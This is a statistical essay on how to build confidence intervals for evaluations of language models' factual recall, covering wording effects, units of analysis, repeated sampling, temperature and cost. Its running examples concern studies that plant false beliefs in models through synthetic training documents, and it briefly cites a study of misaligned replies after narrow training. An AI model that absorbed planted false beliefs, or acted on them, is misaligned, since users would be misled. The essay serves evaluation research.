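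Different wordings provide information that identical repeats don't, because the fact rate is defined for a fixed wording. A hundred answers to "Which bassist helped to form Love and Money?" give a precise rate for that question, but not for "Who was the founding bassist of Love and Money?"

The effect of question wording depends on whether the facts share it. If each fact has its own question, some phrasings will be easy for the model and others awkward. These differences partly cancel across facts, and the spread of the fact averages already includes them. But suppose the evaluator puts all 20 facts into one template, "True or false: ...", which makes the model too ready to agree. Every true statement then scores higher than it otherwise would. The spread of the fact averages doesn't reflect this bias, and adding facts doesn't reduce it.

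Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula that separates these effects. Suppose that *V* wordings are each used for all *n* facts, with *K* answers to each wording of each fact. Leaving out the terms for temperature, the formula is

variance of the mean score = *B*/*n* + *P*/*V* + *I*/(*nV*) + *W*/(*nVK*)

*P* is the variance caused by some wordings being easier overall, and *I* is the variance caused by particular wordings suiting particular facts. *B* and *W* are the between-fact and within-fact variances as before. The term *P*/*V* doesn't contain *n*, so only more wordings can reduce it.

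For example, suppose that a change of template typically moves the mean score by 5 points, so that *P* is 0.0025, and that *I* is zero. With one template and three answers per fact, the true standard error for 20 facts is 11.2 points, slightly more than the 10.0 calculated from the fact averages. With 2,000 facts, the true standard error is 5.1 points, but the one calculated from the fact averages is only 1.0. A nominal 95% interval based on that figure would cover the true mean over wordings only about 30% of the time, because adding facts narrows the interval but does not reduce the error from using a single template.

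An evaluator who can collect three answers per fact would therefore do better to ask once in each of three wordings than three times in one. Compared with repeating one wording, using three cuts the *P* and *I* terms to a third and leaves the *W* term the same. This doesn't apply to a claim about one specific wording, such as a prompt that a product already uses.

Adding facts also can't correct for a lenient grader, which raises every score. Disagreements between graders about particular answers do average out as items are added. In a test where three language models judged whether 141 responses were safe, Messing attributes 44% of the variance to judges disagreeing about particular items and 4% to the wording of the instructions. Intervals that left out variation from wording and judges covered the true value 80% of the time in the safety test and 49% of the time in a task that rated political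 ideology, compared with 93% for intervals that included it.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test with known answers, is closer to an evaluation of facts. There, Messing attributes 43.4% of the variance to the questions and 0.5% to the wording of the prompt. The first figure is divided by the number of questions, but the second is not. With a single wording, the two therefore contribute equally at about 87 questions, and the wording contributes more in a larger test. With 20 questions, the choice of questions contributes over four times as much as the wording. The 0.5% may be too low, since a language model wrote the alternative prompts as close rephrasings of one original. Even so, in a small evaluation of facts with clear answers, adding facts probably helps more than adding wordings, unless the extra wordings replace repeats and so require no extra answers.

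### Facts assigned to conditions within one model

Suppose a researcher tests whether false facts are easier to plant through documents written as news reports or as textbook entries. The researcher randomly assigns 20 of 40 false facts to news reports and the rest to textbook entries, then trains one model on all the documents. Because the facts were individually assigned at random, the fact is the unit of analysis for comparing the two formats in that model. If the fact averages have a variance of 0.20 in each format, as in the invented evaluation, the standard error of the difference is √(0.20/20 + 0.20/20), or 14 percentage points.

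This remains true even if some of the facts are about the same person or place. In an example from Abadie and colleagues, a researcher randomly samples workers and then randomly assigns them to a training programme. Workers in the same industry may have similar earnings, but grouping them by industry would only make the interval too wide.

If the researcher instead assigns whole topics, so that all four facts from one article become news reports and all four from the next become textbook entries, the article is the unit. Abadie and colleagues likewise treat the village as the unit when all the farmers in it receive the same treatment. With the variances assumed for the articles above, the standard error would rise from 14 to 19 points. Assigning each fact separately avoids this increase and takes no extra work.

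How the researcher found the facts can still matter, even when each fact is assigned to a format separately. If the articles are a small sample from a large population, and news reports work well for some articles and badly for others, another draw of articles would give a different average effect. In the variance formula that Abadie and colleagues derive, the term for this extra variation disappears when the average effect is the same in every cluster, which here means every article. An article whose facts are all easy to plant raises the scores in both formats, so it doesn't bias the comparison.

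The design also assumes that the format used for one fact doesn't affect the model's belief in another. This is questionable for language models, because in the experiments that Nadaf builds on, training on narrow material changed how models answered unrelated questions. If news reports made the model more credulous in general, it would also believe the textbook facts more readily, and the measured difference would be too small. Adding more facts wouldn't fix this, but training a separate model on each format could.

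### Claims about a training method

The unit changes, though, if the researcher trains one model on news reports and another on textbook entries. The format then applies to a whole training run, and every fact tested on the same model has the same condition. The run is therefore the unit, and each format has only one run. Hurlbert's leaf bags had the same problem, because all the bags at each depth were in one spot.

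Abadie and colleagues used earnings data for 2.6 million people in the US census to show how much grouping can change a standard error. They compared people in places where at least 55% of residents had some college education with people elsewhere. This variable is the same for everyone in a state, so the effective units are the 50 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia. The estimated difference in log earnings was 0.102. Its standard error was 0.0012 when they treated people as independent and 0.0312 when they grouped them by state, about 26 times as large.

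An evaluator can estimate how much clusters differ from 52 of them, but can't estimate how much training runs differ from one run per method, because nothing in the data separates the effect of the method from the effect of the run. Two runs of the same method can differ in their random starting values, in the order of the training documents, and in the documents themselves if a model generates them afresh each time. Suppose these differences give the true mean score a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. The difference between two runs of the same method would then have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, and a gap of 11 points would be unremarkable, even if the evaluator tested each model on an unlimited number of facts. With three runs per method, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages would be about 3.3 points.

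These figures are invented, but they show a limit of comparisons like the one between 100 and 500 documents per fact. If Sutradhar and Roger trained one model at each setting, their 80 facts can show that one model follows planted facts more often than the other, but not that the number of documents caused the difference. Under the assumed variation between runs, a four-point gap would be unremarkable even if the number of documents had no effect.

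Nadaf used three training runs, but an interval with the prompt as its unit accounts only for variation in the choice of prompts. Reporting the rate for each run would show readers how much the runs vary, though three runs give only a rough idea. This variation is unlikely to matter for Nadaf's main comparison, in which misaligned replies fell from 27.7% to none when an intervention blocked part of the model's internal activity during training. It would matter much more for a difference of a few percentage points.

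Slocum and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by usually training a separate model for each of their 24 facts. Each new fact then normally comes with a new run, so the standard error calculated from the fact averages includes variation between runs as well as between facts. Training a few models on many facts each takes fewer runs, but a claim about the method in general then has to allow for variation in both facts and runs, and adding facts reduces only the part of the error that comes from facts.

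When the claim is about one particular model, the training run is fixed and the facts are the unit. For example, a company that wants to know whether the model it is about to release holds a planted belief doesn't need to know what another run would have produced.

### Questions for choosing the unit

An evaluator can choose the unit of analysis before collecting data. Suppose they use method A to plant 24 facts from six articles in one model and method B to plant the same facts in another, then ask each model about each fact eight times in the same wording. This gives 384 answers. The evaluator can use the following questions to judge what conclusions those answers support.

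1. **What should the result apply to?** If it is only these 24 facts in these two models, then facts and models are both fixed, and the 384 answers all count. A claim about other facts or other training runs needs a sample of them.
2. **What would a repetition of the study replace together?** If the evaluator would draw new articles and write four facts from each, the article is the unit for a claim about other facts, and there are six. If the evaluator drew the 24 facts separately from a long list, the fact is the unit.
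3. **What received each condition as a whole?** Here a training run did, so there is one unit per method. If the evaluator had randomly divided the facts between two conditions within one model, each fact would be a unit.
4. **What is the same for every fact?** The wording is, and so is the grader. The evaluator can vary them, or limit the claim to that wording and that grader.

As it stands, the study can show that the first model recalls these 24 facts more reliably than the second when asked in this way. If the facts were sampled by article, the evaluator would have to group them by article to extend the claim to similar facts. To show that method A is better than method B, the evaluator would have to train more models.

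## How much does a third answer per fact narrow the interval?

Suppose the evaluator treats the fact as the unit and wants to know how well one model would do on facts of this kind. In the invented evaluation, asking about each of the 20 facts three times instead of once lowers the standard error from 11.0 percentage points to 10.0, which makes the 95% interval 9% narrower. This takes 40 extra answers, but asking once about each of four extra facts would have had the same effect.

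The size of the gain depends only on the intraclass correlation, written *ρ* here. The variance of the mean score is (*B* + *W*)/*n* with one answer per fact and (*B* + *W*/3)/*n* with three. Since *B*/(*B* + *W*) is *ρ* and *W*/(*B* + *W*) is 1 − *ρ*, dividing the second variance by the first gives

variance with *K* = 3 ÷ variance with *K* = 1 = *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/3 = (1 + 2*ρ*)/3

The interval's width changes by a factor equal to the square root of the variance ratio. As the number of answers per fact grows, the variance ratio falls toward *ρ*, so repetition cannot make the interval narrower than √*ρ* times its original width.

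| Intraclass correlation | Variance with three answers, relative to one | Interval narrower with three answers by | Interval narrower with unlimited answers by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 42% | 100% |
| 1/3 | 56% | 25% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 83% | 9% | 13% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the correlation is 0, every fact has the same rate, so another answer about an old fact is as informative as an answer about a new one. If the correlation is 1, the model always or never gets each fact right, so the second and third answers only repeat the first. The pooled interval shrinks by 42% in every row because the pooled calculation assumes a correlation of 0. In the invented evaluation, an evaluator who pools the answers would see the standard error fall from 11.0 to 6.3 points and might conclude that the extra answers were well worth collecting.

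A third answer per fact narrows the interval by only 2.4% compared with two. The standard error is 11.0 points with one answer per fact, 10.2 with two, 10.0 with three, 9.8 with five and 9.6 with ten, and it can't fall below 9.5 however many answers each fact gets.

Repetition narrows the interval more in Miller's illustration, where the question rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correlation is 1/3. Miller calculates that two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths, with a limit of two thirds. The corresponding intervals are 18%, 29% and 33% narrower, with a limit of 42%. Miller advises raising *K* until *W*/*K* is much smaller than *B*, and then stopping. With evenly spread rates, *W* is twice *B*, so *K* has to be well above 2. In the invented evaluation, *W* is only a third of *B* before any repetition.

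Wang found that in real evaluations, the accuracies of individual questions roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's mean accuracy. This distribution is U-shaped, with most accuracies near 0 or 1. Its variance is half of *p*(1 − *p*), so whatever the mean, the correlation is 1/2, which lies between the two cases above. Three answers would then narrow the interval by 18% and unlimited answers by 29%.

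The results above apply to claims about a population of facts. For a claim about only the 20 listed facts, collecting three answers per fact instead of one narrows the interval by 42%, whatever the correlation.

### What repeated runs achieved on code problems

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the correlation for programming problems. They took the 100 most recent free problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and asked 16 models to solve each one five times under each of two prompts. They set the temperature to 0.3, except for one model that didn't allow the setting. A solution scored 1 only if LeetCode's automatic judge accepted it. They dropped one problem because five requests to one model returned nothing, which left 99 problems and 15,840 scored runs.

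They also left two models out of the summary figures because their settings were inconsistent or outside the researchers' control. With the more detailed prompt, the intraclass correlation for the other 14 ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo, with a median of 0.744, very close to the invented 0.75. It was this high because, on average, models solved about 80% of problems in either all five runs or none.

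Zhou and colleagues call 1 + *W*/*B*, which equals 1/*ρ*, the "variance ceiling", meaning the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of the score. Its median across models was 1.34, and it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited runs would therefore narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that gained most. By the formula above, three runs would narrow it by about 9% for the median model, 2% for Qwen-Turbo and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash. After five runs, variation between runs made up 6.4% of the variance of the median model's score, so further runs could narrow its interval by only about 3% more.

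In the same data, GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of the problems. Its pooled 95% interval was 8.6 points wide, but it should have been 18.2 points wide for a claim about new problems and 4.1 points wide for a claim about these 99. For the median model, the pooled interval was about half the right width for new problems and about twice the right width for the fixed set. In simulations modelled on three of the systems, pooled 95% intervals covered the population mean only 60% to 72% of the time. Intervals that allowed for the choice of problems failed to separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in a ranking of all 16 models.

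The researchers warn against applying these numbers to other evaluations. They used a temperature of 0.3, but studies that give a model several attempts at a problem commonly use 0.6 to 1.0, which would probably increase the variation between runs. A set with more problems of medium difficulty would also have a higher ceiling. The problems were the latest available and not a random draw, so treating them as a sample from a population is an idealisation. Changing the prompt moved the ceiling by only 0.05 for the median model and at most 0.16 for any model, but this is little evidence about the effect of other temperatures.

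The correlation itself may also be too high or too low. If a provider returned stored responses instead of generating new ones, which the study could not rule out, runs would agree too often and the correlation would be too high. It could be too low because LeetCode rejects programs that run too slowly, and timing can differ between submissions of identical code. The ceiling also applies only to the score of a single model. Repetition can help more when comparing two models on the same facts, because much of the between-fact variance cancels.

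### Is the correlation similar for factual questions?

The closest measurement comes from *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which used 50 randomly chosen questions from FRAMES, a set of factual questions that require combining information from several documents. Each question was asked 64 times. Across eight combinations of model and search tool, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. In the four that had no web search and had to answer from memory, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.71. Over the full range of correlations, three answers per question would narrow the interval by 9% to 19%, and unlimited answers by 14% to 30%.

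GPT-5 with web search had the highest accuracy (77%) and the lowest correlation, while GPT-4o with web search had the highest correlation and an accuracy of 64%. GPT-5's variance between questions was about half of GPT-4o's (0.088 against 0.174), and its variance within questions was about 40% larger. The correlation therefore depends on both the model and the questions, so an evaluator can't look it up for the questions alone.

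Mustahsan and colleagues also give the pooled formula for the standard error, although their results don't seem to use it. For GPT-5 with search, the formula gives an interval of plus or minus 1.5 points. They report plus or minus 8.5 points, about what we would expect with the question as the unit.

FRAMES questions involve several steps, each of which can go wrong in some attempts and not in others. A question about a single fact probably leaves less room for this, so repeated answers to it may be more strongly correlated, but nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for single facts recalled from memory. *WikiProfile* has eight responses to every question, so its data could be used to make one. *HalluLens* (2025) mentions that SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, showed low variation from run to run, but this refers to the total score, which hardly varies between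 runs when there are many questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed 1.6 percentage points, even if every answer is a coin toss.

Grading the same answer repeatedly, instead of collecting more answers, may not help much either, because a grader that misreads an answer once will usually misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge each response in a test set ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between repeated judgments of the same response was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

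### What one answer per fact can't tell the evaluator

One answer per fact is enough for a valid interval for the population mean, apart from the usual problems of having few facts. The spread of the 20 single answers already reflects both the variance between facts and the variance between repeated answers to the same fact, so √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) estimates the right standard error even if we don't know how much each contributes.

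However, an evaluator with only one answer per fact can't separate *B* from *W*. For example, one model might always answer correctly on 60% of facts and never on the rest, while another has a 60% chance of answering correctly on each fact. If the evaluator draws 20 facts and asks about each once, both models produce 20 independent answers with a 60% chance of being correct, so no analysis of those answers can distinguish the models. Yet two more answers per fact would leave the interval unchanged for the first model and narrow it by 42% for the second.

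The fixed-list interval has the same problem. The score on these 20 facts has no error for the first model and a standard error of 11 points for the second. An evaluator with one answer per fact can use the ordinary standard error for a claim about the list, because the within-fact variance can't be larger than the total. The resulting interval is conservative and may be much too wide.

Two or three answers per fact are enough to estimate both variances, though not precisely. With three right-or-wrong answers per fact, the estimate of *W* is the share of facts with mixed answers, divided by three. The invented evaluation would have 3.6 such facts on average, and between two and five about three times in four. With a score of 60%, two mixed facts would give an estimated correlation of 0.86, which implies that the second and third answers narrowed the interval by 5%. Five would give 0.65, which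 implies 12%. From either estimate, an evaluator would know that more facts would help more than a fourth answer, if facts are not too expensive.

The variance of the observed fact averages overestimates *B* because it also contains *W*/*K*. Zhou and colleagues subtract *W*/*K*, but Mustahsan and colleagues' formula doesn't. The omission makes a large difference with two attempts per question but little with 64. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a test of models that use tools, Mustahsan and colleagues estimated a correlation for GPT-4o of 0.43 with two attempts per question and 0.30 with 64. They explain that early estimates overstate the variance between questions, and the missing subtraction would cause such an error.

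Zhou and colleagues see estimating the two variances as the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark, since repeats improve precision so little. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem. When they tried this on half of their problems, the estimated correlation differed from the value in the other half by about 0.1 on average. Using all five runs reduced the difference only to 0.08, because the two halves contained different problems. With 20 facts the error would be larger.

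### Why temperature zero is no substitute

Temperature zero removes the variance between answers (*W*), but in the invented evaluation it also raised the variance between facts (*B*). For right-or-wrong scores with mean *μ*, *W* and *B* add up to *μ*(1 − *μ*), so a change of temperature that leaves the mean the same must increase *B* by as much as it reduces *W*.

In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions in one token, and its rates of correct answers are evenly spread. Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero removes the variance of 1/6 within questions but raises the variance between them from 1/12 to 1/4, so a single answer per question is exactly as precise as before. Asking each question repeatedly would reduce the variance per question from 1/4 towards 1/12 at temperature 1, but would not reduce it at temperature zero.

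Moving to temperature zero may also change the mean. If the rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the mean rises from 2/3 to 3/4, and the variance between questions increases about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. In the invented evaluation, the mean falls to 55% and the standard error becomes 11.1 points, slightly more than with single answers at the original temperature. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, list temperature among the settings that shift a model's performance systematically, and so distinguish its effect from random error.

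There is some evidence of the same trade-off in real evaluations. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, at two temperatures. Most of the noise came from differences between questions at temperature 0.2 and from variation between answers to the same question at 0.8, but the total noise was similar.

If the model answers in a single token, Miller recommends scoring each fact by the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. That probability is the fact rate itself, so one request per fact removes the within-fact variance and gives as much information as unlimited sampled answers. The standard error in the example would then be 9.5 points. This method doesn't work if the model reasons before answering or if the provider doesn't reveal the probabilities.

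### When a new fact costs more than another answer

If the total number of answers is the only limit, the evaluator should ask about as many different facts as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 answers, where the between-question variance is five times the within-question variance. Four answers to each of 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 40 answers to each of ten. They add that once the evaluator runs out of questions, only more answers per question can help.

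New facts are rarely free, though. Somebody has to write the question and check the answer, and for a planted belief there may be a training run to pay for. Let a new fact cost *F* and each answer cost *A*. The total cost is then *n*(*F* + *KA*). For a fixed total, the best *K* is the one that minimises the variance multiplied by the cost:

(*B* + *W*/*K*) × (*F* + *KA*) = *BF* + *WA* + *KBA* + *WF*/*K*

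The first two terms don't depend on *K*. The third grows as the evaluator spends more on repeated answers, and the fourth shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to *K* to zero gives *BA* = *WF*/*K*², so

best *K* = √[(*W*/*B*) × (*F*/*A*)]

Repetition is therefore more useful when answers vary a lot or when facts take a lot of time or money to add. If *F* is zero, only the third term changes with *K*, and one answer per fact is best.

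*K* must be a whole number. Going from *K* to *K* + 1 answers per fact improves precision for the same total cost when *F*/*A* is greater than *K*(*K* + 1) × *B*/*W*. Since *B*/*W* is 3 in the invented evaluation, a second answer is worthwhile when a new fact costs more than 6 answers, a third when it costs more than 18, and a fourth when it costs more than 36.

The table compares two budgets, each enough for 20 facts with three answers each. In the first, facts are free and the budget covers 60 answers. In the second, a new fact costs as much as 27 answers, so the budget equals the cost of 600 answers. Some numbers of facts in the second case are fractional so that the total cost stays the same.

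| Answers per fact | Number of facts if facts are free | Standard error | Number of facts if each costs 27 answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6.3 points | 21.4 | 10.6 points |
| 2 | 30 | 8.4 points | 20.7 | 10.1 points |
| 3 | 20 | 10.0 points | 20.0 | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 12 | 12.6 points | 18.8 | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 6 | 17.6 points | 16.2 | 10.7 points |

If adding a fact takes no resources beyond those for its answers, collecting three answers per fact instead of one makes the interval much wider than it needs to be. If adding a fact takes as much as collecting 27 answers, three answers per fact gives the narrowest interval. Any number from two to five gives one almost as narrow, so the evaluator doesn't need to know exactly how much a fact takes.

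Planted beliefs are an extreme case. If each fact needs its own training run and costs as much as 1,000 answers, the best *K* is about 18. But for the same total cost, the interval with 18 answers per fact would be less than 4% narrower than with three. Researchers may still want many answers per fact for other reasons, such as finding out which beliefs the training failed to plant.

Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula. With their estimate of 0.28 for *W*/*B*, the best *K* is 0.53 times the square root of the cost ratio, so five runs are optimal when a problem costs about 88 times as much as a run. They write that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, but at that ratio the formula gives a best *K* of 1. Because runs come in whole numbers, a second run is worthwhile only once the ratio reaches about 7.

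They also calculate how much wider the interval becomes if an evaluator chooses five runs based on the wrong costs. If problems cost ten times as much as expected, the best number of runs is about 16, and using five makes the interval only 1.3% wider than the best design would. If problems cost a tenth as much as expected, the best number is below two, and using five makes the interval 9% wider. In this example, using too many runs widens the interval more than using too few.

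### Repeating only some of the tasks

An evaluator doesn't have to ask about every fact equally often. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, tested an uneven split using recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. For each of 16 model configurations, they had five pass-or-fail outcomes on each of 880 tasks, and they wanted to estimate the average of these 4,400 outcomes from only 1,100 of them. They were therefore estimating the score on a fixed set of tasks and runs.

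The researchers looked at one randomly chosen outcome for every task and a second outcome for 220 randomly chosen tasks. They then counted how often the two outcomes for a task disagreed. If the two seldom disagree, the unseen outcomes probably resemble the seen ones, and the interval can be narrow. For comparison, the researchers also drew 1,100 of the 4,400 outcomes at random, ignoring which task they belonged to.

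With the new design, the interval was narrower on average for 15 of the 16 configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%. The median reduction in the mean squared error of the score was 87%, which is so large because the design covers every task. A purely random draw misses about 210 of the 880 tasks and samples others several times. Those repeats often add nothing, because all five outcomes agreed on 89% of tasks for the median configuration.

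Narrowing the interval requires a second outcome from some tasks. With one outcome per task and no repeats, the score was already far more accurate than under random drawing, but the median interval was 56% wider. With 15 repeated tasks, the interval was 3% narrower than under random drawing, and with 88 it was 19% narrower. Repeating more than 220 tasks gave little further advantage. Cheng and colleagues prove that with only one outcome per task, an interval guaranteed to work for every possible set of outcomes has to stay wide, even if the score happens to be exactly right, because nothing in the data rules out that the unseen outcomes differ from the observed ones.

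This guarantee doesn't assume independent runs, and it makes the intervals conservative. The nominal 95% intervals covered the true score in at least 99% of the repeated draws. The method also did poorly in several other settings. Skipping some tasks to allow more repeats gave wider intervals than random drawing for all 16 configurations at each of the four budgets where this was tried. In recorded runs of AI agents, where one run could include two attempts, the main version of the method gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 conditions.

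The number of tasks matters too. On constructed data in which all outcomes for a task agreed and about a tenth of the tasks had a second outcome, the interval with 128 tasks was 31% wider than the one from random drawing, and with 512 tasks it was 34% narrower. An evaluation with 20 facts is much smaller than either. If the evaluator repeated only five of the 20 invented facts, they would see 0.6 disagreements on average, and often none, so they would learn very little about *W*. With so few facts, it makes more sense to ask about all of them at least twice, which gives a better estimate of the error in the score on this list.

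## Which interval should be reported when facts are few?

Most of the intervals so far are the mean score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This *normal approximation* relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, however the individual draws are distributed. The approximation can fail with 10 to 50 facts, even if the evaluator has chosen the right unit.

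If an evaluator asks about 20 facts once each and the model gets 19 right, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/20), or 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 85% to 105%. If the model gets all 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct answers can't prove that the model never fails. The upper limit exceeds 100% whenever the model gets one, two or three facts wrong out of 14 or more, so adding facts doesn't remove the problem.

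These impossible limits are one result of estimating the standard error from the score itself. A lucky draw of easy facts raises the score towards 100% and shrinks the standard error, so the interval is narrowest when the score most overstates the true mean. If the true mean is 95%, a model gets 20 out of 20 about 36% of the time, and the interval then has zero width and misses the true mean. As a result, the nominal 95% interval covers the true mean only 64% of the time. For a true mean of 60%, coverage is 93%, so the normal approximation works fairly well in the middle of the range.

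### What simulations found

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show both faults on a real 20-question test of tool use, where some models' intervals extend above 100% and others have zero width. Measuring coverage requires knowing a model's true accuracy, so they simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of right-or-wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this simulation of 80,000 evaluations five times. For every set, they computed several kinds of interval, then counted how often each kind contained the true accuracy.

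With few questions, the normal intervals contained the true accuracy much less often than intended. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. A percentile bootstrap, which resamples the questions and takes the middle 95% of the resampled scores, also did badly. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval came close to the intended coverage at every size.

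The comparison is somewhat biased towards the Bayesian interval, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that their Bayesian method assumes. Under that condition, a Bayesian interval is guaranteed to have the right average coverage. When they tried cases where the assumption was wrong, the Bayesian interval's coverage was still generally at least as high as the normal interval's.

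Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, avoided this issue by fixing the true rate at one value at a time. With a true rate of 95%, the normal interval and the percentile bootstrap each covered it about 66% of the time with 20 observations (the exact figure for the normal interval is the 64% above) and about 40% of the time with 10. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 points of 95%, and at worst 89%.

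Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Each group had its own success rate, which varied around the language model's overall accuracy. With few data, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups had the right coverage, of the methods they tried. The ordinary normal interval and the interval based on Miller's clustered standard error both had the wrong coverage.

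Miller's error bars all rely on the central limit theorem, but Miller measured clustering on three benchmarks with between 250 and 1,045 clusters each. Bowyer and colleagues also accept the theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions. With a score of 60% on 1,000 questions, the normal and Wilson intervals differ by less than a tenth of a point at either end. The two papers still disagree about which method should be the default. Bowyer and colleagues argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples. This argument is convincing for 20 facts.

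Changing the formula doesn't correct a wrong choice of unit, though. In another of Anglin's simulations, 5 to 50 people each contributed about 30 texts. An interval that works well for independent data covered the true rate only about 65% of the time because it treated the texts as independent.

### One answer per fact

With one right-or-wrong answer to each of *n* separately drawn facts, the answers are independent and there are three good choices.

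The *Wilson interval* contains every true mean that a simple test would not reject. For each candidate value *p*, the evaluator asks whether the observed score *s* lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that would apply if *p* were true, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Because this doesn't depend on the observed score, it doesn't vanish when the score is perfect. Solving for the two values of *p* at the edge gives

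[ *s* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. With 12 of 20 facts correct, the interval runs from 39% to 78%. Its midpoint is 58%, not 60%, since the formula pulls the centre towards one half. The pull is about as strong as that of four extra answers, two right and two wrong. The *Agresti–Coull interval* uses this as a shortcut: add two correct and two wrong answers, then apply the ordinary formula. This also gives 39% to 78%, and it is Anglin's default recommendation.

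The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact probabilities. Its lower limit is the true mean at which a model would get 12 or more right only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the true mean at which it would get 12 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. Here the limits are 36% and 81%. Coverage is never below 95% but is often well above it, so the interval is wider than necessary. The extra width may be worth accepting if a decision requires guaranteed coverage.

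The third choice is a Bayesian interval. If every mean between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, then after *c* correct answers out of *n* the mean has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *c* and 1 + *n* − *c*. For 12 correct answers out of 20, this is Beta(13, 9), and cutting off 2.5% at each end leaves 38% to 78%. Given the starting assumption, the evaluator may say that the true mean lies in this range with 95% probability, which a confidence interval does not justify.

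All three formulas require independent facts and answers scored 0 or 1, so none of them applies if the grader gives partial credit. The fact rates don't need to be equal.

### Three answers per fact

With repeated answers, the evaluator can start from the 20 fact averages and compute a *t interval*:

mean score ± *t* × (standard deviation of the fact averages)/√*n*

The multiplier *t* replaces 1.96 because the standard deviation is itself estimated from few facts. It depends on *n* − 1, called the degrees of freedom, and is 2.09 for 20 facts, 2.26 for 10 and 2.78 for five. In the invented evaluation, the standard error is 10.0 points and the interval runs from 39% to 81%. The method works with partial credit and doesn't require an estimate of the intraclass correlation. Near 0 and 100%, however, it has the same faults as the normal interval. If the model always gets 19 facts right and always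 gets the other one wrong, the upper limit is 105%.

A Wilson interval at the effective sample size avoids that. The evaluator divides *s*(1 − *s*) by the squared standard error of the fact averages and uses the result in place of *n* in the Wilson formula. In the example, the effective sample size is 0.24/0.010, or 24, and the interval runs from 40% to 77%. Anglin also multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/*t*)², for the same reason that a t interval uses *t*. This lowers it from 24 to 21 and widens the interval to 39% to 78%.

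Anglin tested this with several texts from each person, so people correspond to facts and texts to answers. The true mean was 90%, and people's own rates had a standard deviation of 10 points. With 5 to 50 people and about three texts from each, the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals with both adjustments had coverage close to 95%, but the normal interval did not, even with the same adjustments.

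The intraclass correlation in that simulation was only about 0.1, so three texts per person gave a design effect of about 1.2, compared with 2.5 in the invented evaluation. With 30 texts per person, the design effect was above 4, and the adjusted Agresti–Coull interval still covered the true mean 94.7% of the time with 20 people. The method therefore probably works for facts too, although a model's fact rates tend to cluster at 0 and 1, whereas the rates for Anglin's people clustered near 90%.

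Bowyer and colleagues wrote that they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered data. Anglin's adjustment provides one, and its main components come from survey statistics of the 1990s.

A bootstrap that resamples whole facts, keeping all three answers to each, needs no formula. In the example, its interval runs from about 41% to 79%. This is about 9% narrower than the t interval because the bootstrap does not adjust for having only 20 facts. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library with a function that resamples whole clusters in this way for repeated answers to one question. The library's Wilson and Clopper–Pearson functions assume independent scores, so an evaluator who gave either function all 60 answers would get the pooled interval.

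In Anglin's simulation with 30 texts per person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage never reached 95%, and it stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people. To correct this, Anglin adds one imaginary person with one correct and one wrong text before resampling. This *regularised cluster bootstrap* had close to 95% coverage with three texts per person, but only 91.7% with 30 texts per person and 20 people. Also resampling the texts within each chosen person raised that 91.7% to 94.7%, but it made the intervals wider than necessary with three texts per person.

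A *hierarchical model* describes the fact rates and the answers together. In the version used by Bowyer and colleagues, each fact rate comes from a Beta distribution with parameters *dθ* and *d*(1 − *θ*), where *θ* is the population mean and *d* controls the spread. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + *d*), so *d* = 1/3 gives 0.75, the value in the invented evaluation, and *d* = 1 gives 0.5, the value that follows from Wang's finding. The prior for *θ* is uniform, and the prior for *d* has mean 1.

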